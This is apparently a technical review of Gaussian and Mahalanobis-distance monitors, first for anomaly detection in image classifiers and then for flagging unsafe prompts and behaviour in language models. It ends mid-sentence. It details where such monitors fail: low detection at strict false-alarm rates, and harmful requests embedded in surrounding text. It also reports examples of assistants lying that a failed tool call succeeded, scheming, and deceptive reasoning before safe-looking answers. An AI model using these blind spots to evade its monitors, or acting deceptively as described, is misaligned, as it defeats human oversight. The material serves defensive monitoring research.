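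3. Project the chosen features to a smaller number of dimensions.
4. Fit one Gaussian per class to the projected features to detect unfamiliar inputs, and a linear classifier to make predictions.

The trace ratio is a proxy for the lower bound in the bi-Lipschitz condition, and accuracy is a proxy for the upper bound because it shows that similar images stay close together.

Jimenez and Katzfuss compared a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with and without spectral normalization. In the normalized network, the trace ratio stayed above 0.2 until the final layer. The ordinary network collapsed at an earlier layer, but several layers before the collapse already classified images about as well as the final layer. Spectral normalization thus seems to delay collapse, and an engineer can get similar features from an ordinary network by using an earlier layer.

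The evidence that this improves detection is thin. The only test with unfamiliar data showed pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous. A ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.99 with ordinary training, with spectral normalization and with a skip connection, so the test was too easy to compare the three. For VGG-16, a type of network where spectral normalization can't give a lower bound, the skip connection raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 1.0. But digits and clothing differ far more than a road with a cable differs from one without.

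Jimenez and Katzfuss also tested ordinary predictions on CIFAR-10. Adding the skip connection to the original wide residual network lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 95.8% and calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.023 to 0.005. With spectral normalization, the error was 0.022. But the model with the skip connection also had a different last layer, a classifier that averages over uncertain weights. That change alone could explain the better calibration, even if the earlier features contributed nothing.

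A small example in their appendix is closer to an in-class anomaly. Each input has two coordinates, and the label depends almost entirely on the sign of the first. They took a training point and changed only its second coordinate, which left its class the same. With strict spectral normalization, the change was still visible at the penultimate layer. With a looser limit, the original and changed points merged there, but an earlier layer kept them apart. An engineer would hope to find the same pattern for the cable, but the example's training data already varied along the second coordinate, while the car's training data contains nothing like the cable.

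The projection is the weakest step for this purpose. The chosen layer of the ResNet-50 has 131,072 features, and a full covariance matrix would take about 69 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Summing over that many directions would also make a deviation in any one of them harder to detect. With all of them, the monitor would flag only about 5.5% of frames in which the cable deviates by five standard deviations in one direction, compared with 17% in the earlier example with 640 features.

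To avoid this, Jimenez and Katzfuss ignore correlations between channels and keep the directions in which the training features vary most. They checked that the projection preserved the trace ratio and the accuracy. For the ResNet-50, for example, the ratio went from 0.28 to 0.50 and the accuracy from 95% to 94%. But both numbers apply only to ordinary images. If the cable moves the features in a direction where ordinary frames hardly vary, the projection removes the deviation the engineer hoped to find in the earlier layer.

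Using several layers avoids having to pick one. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) rescales the features at several stages to length 1 and measures their cosine similarity to each class's average feature. Ray's detector combines intermediate and penultimate features for the same reason. Neither method requires retraining the classifier, but each added layer brings more irrelevant variation that the scoring method has to discount.

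### Learning from a second network

If the network never learned to represent the anomaly, another network may have. Yang and colleagues designed Teacher-Guided Training for classifiers trained on images from a single visual domain, where they expect domain-sensitivity collapse. The teacher is a small DINOv2 model with fixed weights, and the student is the classifier to be deployed.

For each training image $x$, the teacher computes a feature $u(x)$. Let $\mu$ be the average of these features, and let $P$ project onto the directions that separate the teacher's class means. The student's target is what remains after the projection:

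$$r(x)=(I-P)\,(u(x)-\mu).$$

This residual describes how the image differs from others in ways unrelated to its label, such as lighting, texture or style. A small additional network $g$ tries to predict it from the student's feature $h(x)$, and the student minimizes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\big[1-\cos\big(g(h(x)),\,r(x)\big)\big],$$

averaged over the training images, with $\lambda=1$. To lower the second term, the student has to keep information that the classification loss alone would let it discard. After training, the engineer deletes the teacher and $g$, so the deployed classifier runs as fast as before.

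Yang and colleagues report FPR@95 with the roles reversed, as the share of ordinary images the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. The table gives this share for the Mahalanobis distance, averaged over their eight datasets.

| Features | Other domains | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, Teacher-Guided Training | 13.9% | 59.1% |
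| DINOv2, ordinary fine-tuning | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, Teacher-Guided Training | 21.5% | 64.2% |
| The teacher alone | 1.1% | 81.2% |

For the ResNet-50, the method reduced false alarms by 11.6 percentage points on other domains and 11.1 points on held-out classes. The effective rank of the features rose in 39 of 40 training splits. On yoga poses, it went from 4.5 to 47. Classification accuracy improved slightly on average but fell 4.1 points on the yoga dataset. The improvement was much smaller when the student was itself a DINOv2 network. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between student and teacher, which leaves the student little new to learn.

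The last row of the table confirms that rich features alone aren't enough. The teacher is nearly perfect on other domains but worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on held-out classes. It may do well on other domains partly because its training data included similar pictures, which is why Yang and colleagues added chest X-rays to their tests.

The student only partly combines the strengths of both networks, since its false alarm rate on other domains is still nearly thirteen times the teacher's. An engineer could instead run the teacher alongside the classifier and raise an alarm when either monitor does. Many systems could run both, because the small DINOv2 has about 21 million parameters, slightly fewer than a ResNet-50. Teacher-Guided Training makes more sense when a system can't run a second network or when held-out classes matter more, though an alarm that flags 59% of ordinary images would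 still be useless in a car.

It is uncertain whether the method would preserve information about a cable. The student learns to predict the teacher's residual on the training frames, none of which contains a cable. Representing shadows, wet asphalt and tar lines reduces the student's loss because these vary from frame to frame. If the teacher has a direction that responds only to cables on roads, its value hardly changes across the training frames, so learning it doesn't reduce the loss. The student will detect the cable only if it resembles something that did vary, such as a crack or the shadow of an overhead wire. The teacher doesn't have this limitation, which is another reason to keep it.

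Other training methods encourage variety without a teacher. Harun and colleagues apply a loss to their encoder that favours high entropy, which would fall towards minus infinity if every class shrank to a point. But the loss does not favour the differences worth keeping over any others. Yang and colleagues also tried supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. With the Mahalanobis distance, it raised false alarms to 32.0% on other domains and 80.8% on held-out classes.

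### Scoring the principal and residual subspaces separately

The easiest repairs change only the score, not the network. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* proposes one called D-KNN. A few directions of large variance can dominate a straight-line distance, so D-KNN splits the features into a principal part, which mostly reflects the class, and a residual part, and scores each on its own scale.

The engineer first rescales the training features to length 1 and finds their principal components. For CIFAR-10, the principal subspace consists of the first $C-1=9$ components, and for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it contains as many as are needed to cover 95% of the variance. The residual subspace is everything else. In each subspace, the method adds the average feature back to the projected one and rescales the result to length 1 again. It then measures the distance $s$ to the $k$-th nearest training example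 and converts it to a calibrated score:

$$\tilde s=\frac{s-m}{\sigma},$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of this distance among training examples. The alarm score is the average of the two calibrated scores.

Suppose a typical "clear road" frame is at distance 1 from its neighbours in the principal subspace and 0.01 in the residual subspace, and the cable raises the residual distance to 0.1. Ignoring the extra rescaling, the total distance grows from about 1.00005 to 1.005. This half-percent increase would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between frames. But if ordinary residual distances have a standard deviation of 0.002, the calibrated residual score is $(0.1-0.01)/0.002=45$, so the monitor would easily detect the cable.

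According to a theorem in the paper, this advantage grows without limit as the classes collapse. If unfamiliar inputs lie at least $\Delta$ further out than ordinary ones on average, their mean calibrated score is at least $\Delta/\sigma$. With the threshold halfway, at $\Delta/2\sigma$, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of false alarms to $4\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, which vanishes as $\sigma\to0$. But the theorem assumes that $\Delta$ stays fixed while $\sigma$ shrinks, so it does not apply if training shrinks the cable's deviation in proportion or erases it. The proof also limits only false alarms, so the monitor could still miss most unfamiliar inputs if a few extreme ones raised the average.

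In experiments, D-KNN usually improved on an ordinary nearest-neighbour distance. The table gives FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted when 95% of familiar images are accepted. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rows come from a wide residual network, and the ImageNet rows come from a ResNet-50.

| Familiar data and test | Nearest neighbour | D-KNN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of seven datasets | 30.3% | 17.5% |
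| CIFAR-100, average of seven datasets | 36.8% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-100, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31.3% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet, average of seven datasets | 57.1% | 54.6% |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 64.9% | 74.5% |

The improvement on handwritten digits is the paper's main example of a detector that overlooks simple images. But the energy score accepted only 0.01% of the digits on the same network, so not all existing detectors have this problem. The problem also depends on the network. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the ordinary nearest-neighbour distance accepted 1.6% of the digits, while D-KNN accepted 5.5%. Two older methods came close to D-KNN's averages or beat them. On average, ViM, which combines class scores with the length of the residual, accepted 18.4% on CIFAR-10, and ReAct, which trims extreme activations, accepted 53.6% on ImageNet.

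Splitting the space should matter less for a Gaussian monitor, because the Mahalanobis distance already divides by the variance in every direction. D-KNN's scaling is cruder because it uses a single scale for the whole residual. *MaRS* (2026) examined the residual features of a model fitted to images of tumour tissue and found over 90% of their variance in fewer than a third of the directions. Unfamiliar cell images deviated most clearly in the remaining directions, where ordinary images hardly varied. A uniform distance lets the high-variance directions dominate again, so *MaRS* applies a Mahalanobis distance within the residual.

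The residual may also help check whether an image belongs to its predicted class. *CORE* (2026) computed the average residual direction of each class from correctly classified training images, then measured the cosine between a new image's residual and the average for its predicted class. This cosine was higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, by 0.267 and 0.325 in two transformers but only by 0.048 to 0.086 in convolutional networks. A monitor could use it to flag a frame that is classified as "clear road" but has a residual unlike those of other "clear road" frames. However, the measured gaps are averages over images from other datasets, and a cable might change the cosine far less.

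### How close the tests come to an in-class anomaly

Most of these results concern datasets unlike the training data, such as images of house numbers. For each repair, the table lists the test closest to the cable example.

| Repair | What it costs | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization with residual connections | retraining, sometimes a new architecture | corrupted images of known classes | detected better than by other single-pass methods |
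| Probabilistic skip connection | choosing a layer and fitting a projection | change to an irrelevant coordinate in a toy example | visible at an earlier layer |
| Teacher-Guided Training | retraining with a teacher | held-out classes from the same domain | false alarms fell from 70.1% to 59.1% |
| D-KNN | storing and searching two sets of training features | corrupted images of known classes | accepted images fell from 47.7% to 44.5% |

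Corrupted images are closer to in-class anomalies than images from held-out classes are, because a noisy photograph of a bicycle still shows a bicycle. A car would nonetheless need to detect that its camera was failing. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* tested seven kinds of corruption on CIFAR-100. The energy score accepted 84.1% of the corrupted images, while the ordinary nearest-neighbour distance accepted 47.7%, so the penultimate features contained much information about the damage that the energy score missed. Splitting the space lowered the share accepted by only another 3.2 points, so most of that information was available without it.

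The benefit of the split depended on the type of damage. For Gaussian noise, the share of accepted images fell from 31.5% to 24.0%, but for zoom blur it hardly changed (68.5% and 68.6%). Noise and blur also alter the whole image, whereas the cable alters a small part of it, so a monitor could detect a failing camera and still miss a thin object on the road.

The repairs can be tried in order of how much work they take. Reweighting the penultimate features requires only a new fit to stored data, while reading an earlier layer also requires choosing and compressing that layer. An engineer can try both on the existing network, using a known subtype of "clear road" as a practice anomaly. If neither detects the subtype, the next option, before retraining, is to run a general-purpose network alongside the classifier. The practice subtype has to be absent from the data used to fit the Gaussians,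 the projection and any teacher-guided student. Otherwise, the test would measure how well the monitor handles a variation it was fitted on.

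## How well do Gaussian monitors separate labelled safe and unsafe cases in language models?

A language model is also a classifier, but its classes are tokens, the words and word pieces that make up text. At every position it turns the text so far into a feature $h$, and its last layer scores each token that could come next. "Safe" and "unsafe" are not among these classes. People who build a monitor add those labels by collecting prompts of both kinds, so neural collapse theory does not directly predict how the features of safe and unsafe prompts will be arranged.

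### Tokens as classes

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions for neural collapse, and language modelling meets none of them. The number of classes should be at most one more than the number of features, but the classes are tokens, and GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 of them and Llama 3.1's about 128,000, far more than the number of features in either model. The classes should be equally common, but a few tokens make up much of any text. Identical inputs should have the same label, but over half the sequences in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, begin with "Once upon a time", and only about three quarters of those continue with a comma. Finally, training should continue well past zero error, but developers usually stop after a few passes through the data.

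The number of classes also matters for a monitor. In a ten-class image classifier, most directions in feature space have no effect on the prediction. In a language model with more tokens than features, the differences between the last layer's weight vectors can span the whole feature space, so a deviation in any direction may change the probability of some token. Training therefore favors keeping many more distinctions than a ten-class task requires.

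Wu and Papyan trained models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, which contains 29,233 distinct tokens. They measured spread by averaging the following quantity over all pairs of tokens:

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^4}.$$

Here $\sigma_c^2$ is the average squared distance of the features that precede token $c$ from their mean $\mu_c$. The measure fell sharply in larger models, and models with less spread predicted new text better. The network's choice of token also agreed more often with the nearest-mean rule (NC4). There are too many class means to form a simplex, but they did spread out more evenly. NC3 requires the last layer's weights to line up with the class means, and they did not.

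To separate the effect of collapse from that of model size, Wu and Papyan compared 21 copies of one small model that differed only in how the training data were shuffled. Lower spread still correlated with better predictions, but only weakly ($R^2=0.19$, $p=0.049$), and with seven properties tested, one such result could easily arise by chance. Agreement with the nearest-mean rule correlated much more strongly with better predictions ($R^2=0.49$, $p=0.0001$).

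A bigger problem is that the measure divides by the fourth power of the distance. The usual version divides by the squared distance, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the features. With the fourth power, multiplying every feature by 10 lowers the measure a hundredfold, although the classes overlap as much as before. Class means were longer in the wider and longer-trained models, so part of the fall in the measure probably reflects scale. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that the same extra power produced a false trend of two orders of magnitude in an earlier version of that work.

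Abrahao instead measured shares of the total variance in 14 pretrained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Variation among features that precede the same token made up 79% to 91% of the variance in 13 models and 69% in the other. This share is the trace ratio $t$ when tokens are the classes and common tokens are weighted more heavily, so all 14 models are far above the 0.2 cutoff for a collapsed layer. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size.

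Two other papers, both about tokens, found more collapse in special cases. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) found that within-class collapse increased during training in small next-token models when each class had the same number of examples. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) found that language models trained to reduce social bias were more collapsed than ordinary ones.

### Why token collapse says little about safety categories

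Abrahao proves that features must keep some spread when the choice between two related tokens depends on context. Suppose a model chooses between "he" and "she", and let $q$ be the probability of "he". The log-odds are $u^\top h$ plus a constant, where $u$ is the difference between the two tokens' weights. The curve that turns log-odds into a probability has a slope of at most $1/4$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(u^\top h)\ge 16\,\mathrm{Var}(q).$$

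If $q$ is 0.9 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, its variance is 0.16, and the log-odds must have a variance of at least 2.56. This variance must come from the features. The full bound replaces $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ with a measure of how much the context reveals about the choice. It held for all 286 token pairs from four models, but it was loose, as the median variance was 21 times the minimum it requires.

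If all safe prompts had the same last-layer feature, the model would begin its answer to each one with the same token probabilities, whether the user wanted a word translated or two numbers added. The model therefore can't give useful answers if the "safe" category collapses exactly at that layer. Prompts the model refuses could cluster more easily, because many refusals open with the same few words.

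Even if features collapsed to exactly one point per next token, safe and unsafe prompts would not collapse to one point each. Safe prompts would occupy as many points as their answers have distinct first tokens. A safe prompt answered with "I recommend" and a harmful one answered with "I can't" would share a point, because both answers begin with "I", so no monitor on that layer could separate them. Evaluating a safety monitor therefore requires separate measurements, with safe and unsafe prompts as the classes.

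### The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, built a Gaussian monitor from labelled prompts. Its prototypes are the class means and a covariance matrix.

1. Run each labelled prompt through the language model and store the feature of the prompt's last token at every layer.
2. At each layer, compute the mean of the safe prompts, the mean of the harmful prompts and one shared, regularized covariance matrix.
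3. For a new prompt, compute the Mahalanobis distance to both means and convert the two distances to a probability that the prompt is harmful, as in Gaussian discriminant analysis.
4. Combine the layers' probabilities with learned weights. A penalty on the weights sets many of them to zero, so the final monitor reads only some of the layers.

The paper prints the formula for step 3 without a minus sign, which would favour the more distant class and must be a misprint.

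Because the classes share a covariance, the monitor's boundary at each layer is linear. The monitor has no separate test for prompts that lie far from both class means. Detecting such outliers is the task of monitors fitted only to safe data.

The monitor adds negligible computation because the model already computes the features. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the monitor on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and tested it on eight datasets, including WildGuardMix's test set. They compared it with guard models, which are separate language models trained to recognize harmful text, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful prompts caught). The last row of the table shows the score of a rule that flags every prompt, calculated from the number of safe and harmful prompts in each dataset.

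| Monitor | Mean F1 over eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Prototypes on OLMo2-7B | 90.2 |
| WildGuard (7B guard model) | 88.9 |
| Prototypes on Llama-8B | 88.3 |
| Prototypes on Mistral-7B | 87.6 |
| Prototypes on Qwen3-8B | 86.0 |
| Granite Guardian (8B guard model) | 85.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B guard model) | 79.6 |
| ShieldGemma (9B guard model) | 73.1 |
| Flagging every prompt | 70.8 |

The prototypes beat most guard models with every language model, but they beat WildGuard only with OLMo2. The last row shows how high a monitor can score on this metric despite raising too many alarms. Two of the eight datasets contain no safe prompts, so false alarms are impossible there. A third, WildJailbreak, has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 safe ones, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 95.0. The prototypes scored lower than that with Llama, Mistral and Qwen3, between 92.0 and 94.7.

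Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested the monitors on seven separate collections of harmless prompts and found an average false-alarm rate of about 1%. That average gives easy collections as much weight as realistic ones. The Llama-8B monitor flagged none of 1,319 school maths problems but 3.9% of 805 general instructions. The rate also depended on the language model. In one collection of exam questions, the method flagged none on the ordinary Llama-8B but 51% on a version trained to imitate the reasoning of a DeepSeek model.

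Using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for covariance, improved the monitors more than using several layers did. Across the four language models, replacing straight-line distance with Mahalanobis distance raised mean F1 by an average of 8.0 points when the monitor used only the last layer, and by 5.8 points when it used several. Adding layers to the Mahalanobis version gained 1.7 points. If the spread within the classes were the same in every direction, both distances would always give the same classification. The gain is therefore good evidence that the spread is very uneven, but not that it is small.

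Mean F1 was also higher on fine-tuned models, by about 10 points for the instruction-trained versions of Llama-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B compared with the base versions, which had only been pretrained. For OLMo2, it rose from 80.0 to 89.6 after training on example answers and reached 90.2 after the later stages. On the base models, the monitor did reasonably well on prompts like those used to fit it and worse on other datasets. Fine-tuning may have either tightened the two classes or made the difference between their means more consistent across datasets.

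### Geometry-Lite and the cost of unfamiliar benchmarks

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, compared several kinds of boundary on nine instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and seven benchmarks of safe and unsafe prompts. Like the prototype monitor, their probe reads the feature of the prompt's last token at every layer. It computes three margins there:

- The centroid margin is the straight-line distance to the mean of the unsafe prompts minus the distance to the mean of the safe ones.
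- The neighbour margin compares the average cosine distance to the eight nearest unsafe prompts with that to the eight nearest safe ones.
- The linear margin is the score of a logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on the labels.

The probe summarizes how each margin varies across the layers in 13 numbers, such as its final value and the share of layers on the unsafe side. A last logistic regression combines the 39 numbers from all three margins. The centroid margin is the closest to a Gaussian monitor, because it picks the same class as one whose covariance is equal in all directions.

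On test prompts from the same seven benchmarks, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.941 for the best single layer. In a harder test, Sim and Park trained it on six benchmarks and tested it on the seventh. They chose three benchmarks in advance as hard because these consist of real users' prompts, human labels or preference data. When the held-out benchmark was one of these three, the average AUROC was 0.821, and the probe detected 29% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate.

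| Margins used | AUROC, same benchmarks | AUROC, hard held-out benchmarks | Unsafe prompts caught at 5% false alarms, hard held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.883 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Neighbour | 0.942 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Linear | 0.950 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

The centroid margin separated safe from unsafe prompts least well on the training benchmarks and best on the hard held-out ones. The other margins fit details of the training prompts that did not carry over. The average linear margins of safe and unsafe prompts were about 4.0 within-class standard deviations apart on the training benchmarks, but only 1.2 on the hard held-out ones. For the centroid margin, the gap fell only from 1.5 to 1.4.

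Class means did not always have the advantage. The full probe averaged 0.898 over all seven held-out benchmarks, and the centroid margin alone averaged 0.874. A related method that projects features onto the line between the two means scored higher than the full probe on ToxicChat (0.877 against 0.798) but lower on DoNotAnswer (0.868 against 0.974).

These results seem to conflict with the large gain that Chrabąszcz and colleagues found from replacing straight-line distance, since seven of their eight test datasets were also absent from training. The two tests use different datasets, and F1, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. Sim and Park did not test a Mahalanobis margin, so it isn't clear whether it would perform as well as the centroid margin on the hard benchmarks.

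### Why a high AUROC can go with few detections

AUROC equals the detection rate averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Operators of a deployed monitor can tolerate only the lowest of these rates, and those below 1% make up a hundredth of the average. One monitor could catch every unsafe case at false-alarm rates below 1% and another could catch none, yet their AUROCs could differ by only 0.01.

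Suppose the scores of safe prompts are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unsafe prompts are Gaussian with mean $d$ and the same standard deviation. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{detection rate at 1\% false alarms}=\Phi(d-2.33).$$

Only 1% of safe prompts score above the threshold of 2.33. At that threshold, a monitor with $d=2.5$ catches only 57% of unsafe prompts, even though its AUROC is 0.96.

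The alarms are much less useful when unsafe prompts are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are unsafe. The monitor would catch 57 of them and flag 999 of the 99,900 safe prompts, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. Raising the threshold until half the alarms were correct would reduce the detection rate from 57% to about 12%. A monitor with these scores could still help choose which conversations a slower, more accurate system should examine, but using it alone to block prompts would turn away many harmless users.

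Geometry-Lite did somewhat worse at low false-alarm rates than this model predicts. On the familiar benchmarks, it caught 75% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate and 41% at a 1% rate. On the hard held-out benchmarks, it caught 9.7% at a 1% rate. If one prompt in a thousand were unsafe and the rest resembled the safe prompts in the hard benchmarks, about one alarm in a hundred would be correct at that 1% rate.

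### The same gap in 12 models

Llorente-Saguer's *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (April 2026) found a similar gap in 12 small models from four families. The main experiment took the largest value of each feature over all the tokens in a prompt and projected the result onto one direction, fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The simplest direction was the difference between the class means, and a second was adjusted to raise the AUROC on the fitting data. Their AUROCs were close, at 0.975 and 0.982, but at a 1% false alarm rate the mean difference caught 70.6% of harmful prompts and the adjusted direction caught 79.7%.

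The table compares detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate with the rates an equal-variance Gaussian model would predict from the AUROC. The predictions are rough because most use AUROCs averaged over several models.

| Monitor and test | AUROC | Predicted detection | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry-Lite, same benchmarks | 0.955 | 53% | 41% |
| Geometry-Lite, hard held-out benchmarks | 0.821 | 15% | 10% |
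| Mean difference, 12 models | 0.975 | 67% | 71% |
| Adjusted direction, 12 models | 0.982 | 74% | 80% |
| ShieldGemma, same prompts as the 12 models | 0.939 | 44% | 30% |

Where the measured rate is lower than predicted, some safe prompts probably have much higher scores than a Gaussian would produce. ShieldGemma's results fit this explanation. It did worst when the safe prompts came from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, catching only 15% to 31% of harmful prompts.

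The best guard models did better than the directions. Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and WildGuard caught 99.6%. Llama Guard 3 did much worse in the F1 comparison, which used different prompts, so a guard model's rank in one test doesn't reliably predict its rank in another.

The higher detection rates in the 12-model study don't show that its directions are better than Geometry-Lite, because its prompts were probably easier. The harmful and harmless prompts used for fitting came from different datasets, and Llorente-Saguer noticed that nearly all the harmful ones ended in a full stop while the harmless ones did not. A rule based only on final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. The study removed the punctuation before fitting, but other differences in style between the datasets may remain. On harmful prompts from two other sources, the directions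 still had an average AUROC of at least 0.96. The detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate are also imprecise, because only seven or eight of the study's 750 safe test prompts determine the threshold.

Llorente-Saguer recommends reporting a detection rate at a low false-alarm rate alongside AUROC. In the study, a direction fitted to the base version of Gemma-3 was applied to the instruction-tuned version. Its AUROC of 0.922 seemed acceptable, but its detection rate at 1% false alarms was only 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted to the tuned version. Builders should therefore refit a monitor after each round of fine-tuning.

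### Where in the prompt the monitor looks

The fitted direction also depends on which tokens the monitor uses. In four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to the largest values over all tokens and another to the last token alone, at the same layer. Both directions separated harmful from harmless prompts well, but they were about 73 degrees apart. Two random directions in a space with a thousand features would usually be within a few degrees of perpendicular, so these two partly overlap, but neither can be the model's only representation of harm.

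*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested probes that read only the last token in three instruction-tuned models. The probes caught about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% when other text surrounded the same requests. They also flagged 23% to 36% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. In many missed cases, the probe's score was high at the harmful request but fell by the end of the prompt. Using the highest score at any position did not solve the problem, because it flagged every XSTest prompt.

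Doda then fitted a Gaussian model of the whole sequence to each class. The model reduces each token's feature to 64 dimensions and assumes that the prompt moves between two hidden states, each with its own Gaussian. The score is the average log-likelihood ratio per token between the harmful and harmless models. It caught 97% to 98% of the surrounded requests and flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest prompts. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the Gaussians and how much from reading the earlier tokens. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor.

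### Harmful requests and harmful behavior

All of these monitors were tested on prompts, usually before the model began its answer, and the labels describe what the user asked for. A case in which the model answers a harmless request by lying about its own work would therefore be labelled safe.

Four models in the 12-model study had their refusal mechanism removed, which makes them far more likely to comply with harmful requests. The AUROC for detecting those requests was within 0.003 of that for the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. The features thus showed that a request was harmful whether or not the model had a working refusal mechanism, so an alarm based on them can't distinguish the two kinds of model.

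Chrabąszcz and colleagues came closest to testing behavior, by measuring how answers changed when the system refused every prompt the monitor flagged. With Mistral-7B, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 78% to 16%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.9% to 6.2%. This is a large practical benefit, but the monitor still judged only the request. They also read the features of reasoning models after the models had finished their written reasoning, which raised F1 by at most half a point for models above 1.7 billion parameters.

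*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a larger effect of timing in three reasoning models. The features of harmful and harmless prompts were weakly separated during the reasoning but much better separated just before the answer. The labels again describe the prompts. The study infers that unsafe reasoning can precede an answer that looks safe, which would be a reason to label and monitor the reasoning separately.

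### Spread within the safe and unsafe categories

This literature appears to contain no direct measurement of collapse in the safety categories, such as the trace ratio or effective rank with safe and unsafe prompts as the classes. The closest measurements mostly describe how far apart the categories are. The reasoning-model study measured the distance between the two means, which doesn't show the spread around them.

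*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) found that safety training increased the Bhattacharyya distance, which takes spread into account, between safe and harmful prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, this distance is one eighth of the squared Mahalanobis distance between their means. The Bhattacharyya distance rises whether the clusters tighten or their means move apart, so the increase does not by itself show collapse.

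*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 language models often failed to distinguish opposed moral categories and only weakly preserved how typical each case was of its category. Neural collapse could explain the loss of typicality information, but it should also have made the opposed categories easy to tell apart.

The separations that Sim and Park report allow a rough estimate along one direction. If two equally common classes are $d$ within-class standard deviations apart in some direction, the trace ratio in that direction is

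$$t=\frac{1}{1+d^2/4}.$$

For the linear margin, $d$ was about 4.0 on the training prompts, which gives a trace ratio of 0.20, the cutoff for a collapsed layer. On new prompts from the same benchmarks, $d$ was about 2.2 and the ratio was 0.46, and on the hard held-out benchmarks the ratio was 0.73. Each margin was fitted to roughly 2,000 prompts in a space with at least 2,048 features, where a linear boundary can separate almost any labelling of the training data. The apparent collapse on the training prompts therefore comes mostly from fitting the boundary. New safe and unsafe prompts remained widely spread even in the direction chosen to separate them.

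## Can a monitor catch unsafe behavior it has no examples of?

A monitor trained on labelled prompts learns only the kinds of misuse that its builders thought to collect. One-class monitoring needs no unsafe examples. The builders fit a distribution to the language model's features for cases they trust, then flag any new case that falls too far from that distribution. This could in principle catch misbehavior that nobody has seen before.

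If the monitor fits a single Gaussian to the trusted features, its score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to their mean. There is no unsafe Gaussian to compare with, so a harmless deviation gets the same score as a harmful one at the same distance.

### Unusual and unsafe are different properties

A one-class monitor measures only how unusual a case is, so it works to the extent that unsafe cases are also unusual. It could flag a harmless recipe request because the language is missing from the trusted data, and it could miss a fluent lie about a routine task because the lie may look ordinary.

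Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, scheming and lying about using software tools. In one example, every tool call in the training data succeeds and counts as safe. In the test, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model accepts the conversation because it has learned that tool calls are safe, while a detector of unusual text flags it because of the error message.

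On average, the guard model alone caught 39% of the new failures. Adding the Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, raised this to 45%. Feng and colleagues got a smaller gain from using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. They set the threshold on harmless conversations similar to the training data, so the 45% doesn't reflect how many unusual but harmless conversations the monitor would flag. Their benchmark tests this separately with 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili.

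### Sparse autoencoders, clusters and masks

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tried to make one-class monitoring more sensitive by ignoring most of the variation in the features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a feature $h$ as a much longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h+b_E),\qquad \hat h=W_D z+b_D.$$

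ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $\hat h$ reconstructs $h$. Training minimizes the average of $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$ over safe examples. The first term preserves the information in $h$, and the second pushes entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry, called a unit here, ideally corresponds to a single concept. For Llama 3 8B, $z$ has 16,384 units, of which about 66 are active for a typical input.

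The simpler of the two methods works as follows:

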